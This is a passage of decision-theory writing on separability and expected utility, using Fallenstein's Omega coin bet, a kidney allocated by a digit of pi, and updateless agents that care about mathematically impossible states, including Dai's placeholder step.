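One of Fallenstein's examples shows that the kind of uncertainty can determine whether we need separability. Omega invites you to bet by post on a fair coin. You win $10,000 for correctly betting heads, $100 for correctly betting tails, and $1 if you are wrong. There is a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, in which case it cancels the game and sends you a science fiction book. Fallenstein concludes that you should bet heads, because the bet makes no difference if Omega is away. If the 3% is uncertainty about which multiverse state obtains, this reasoning is as good as it would be in a single world.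 But if Omega is away on 3% of the branch weight, some of your successors receive the book, and we need separability to conclude that their books are irrelevant to the bet.

Allais and Diamond thought that unrealized alternatives could matter, so the fact that only one state obtains is no stronger an objection to them for states of the whole multiverse than for states of a single world. But their position is harder to hold when the uncertainty is mathematical. If the doctor uses a digit of pi to allocate the kidney and the first patient gets it, the second could not have gotten it by that method, even though the doctor may have thought that each patient had an even chance.

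The argument is weaker for some updateless agents. If Omega consults a digit of pi and then asks for $100, an agent that pays is acting for the sake of a mathematically impossible state. It might pay only because it chose its policy before it knew the digit. But it might also care about the impossible state as though it existed beside the real one. It could then prefer one combination of the two states to another for reasons that concern neither state alone, as it could with coexisting worlds. To represent such preferences, we would have to include the impossible states in U, and expected utility would then apply to even less. Dai's algorithm keeps them outside U and averages over them, a step he called a placeholder.
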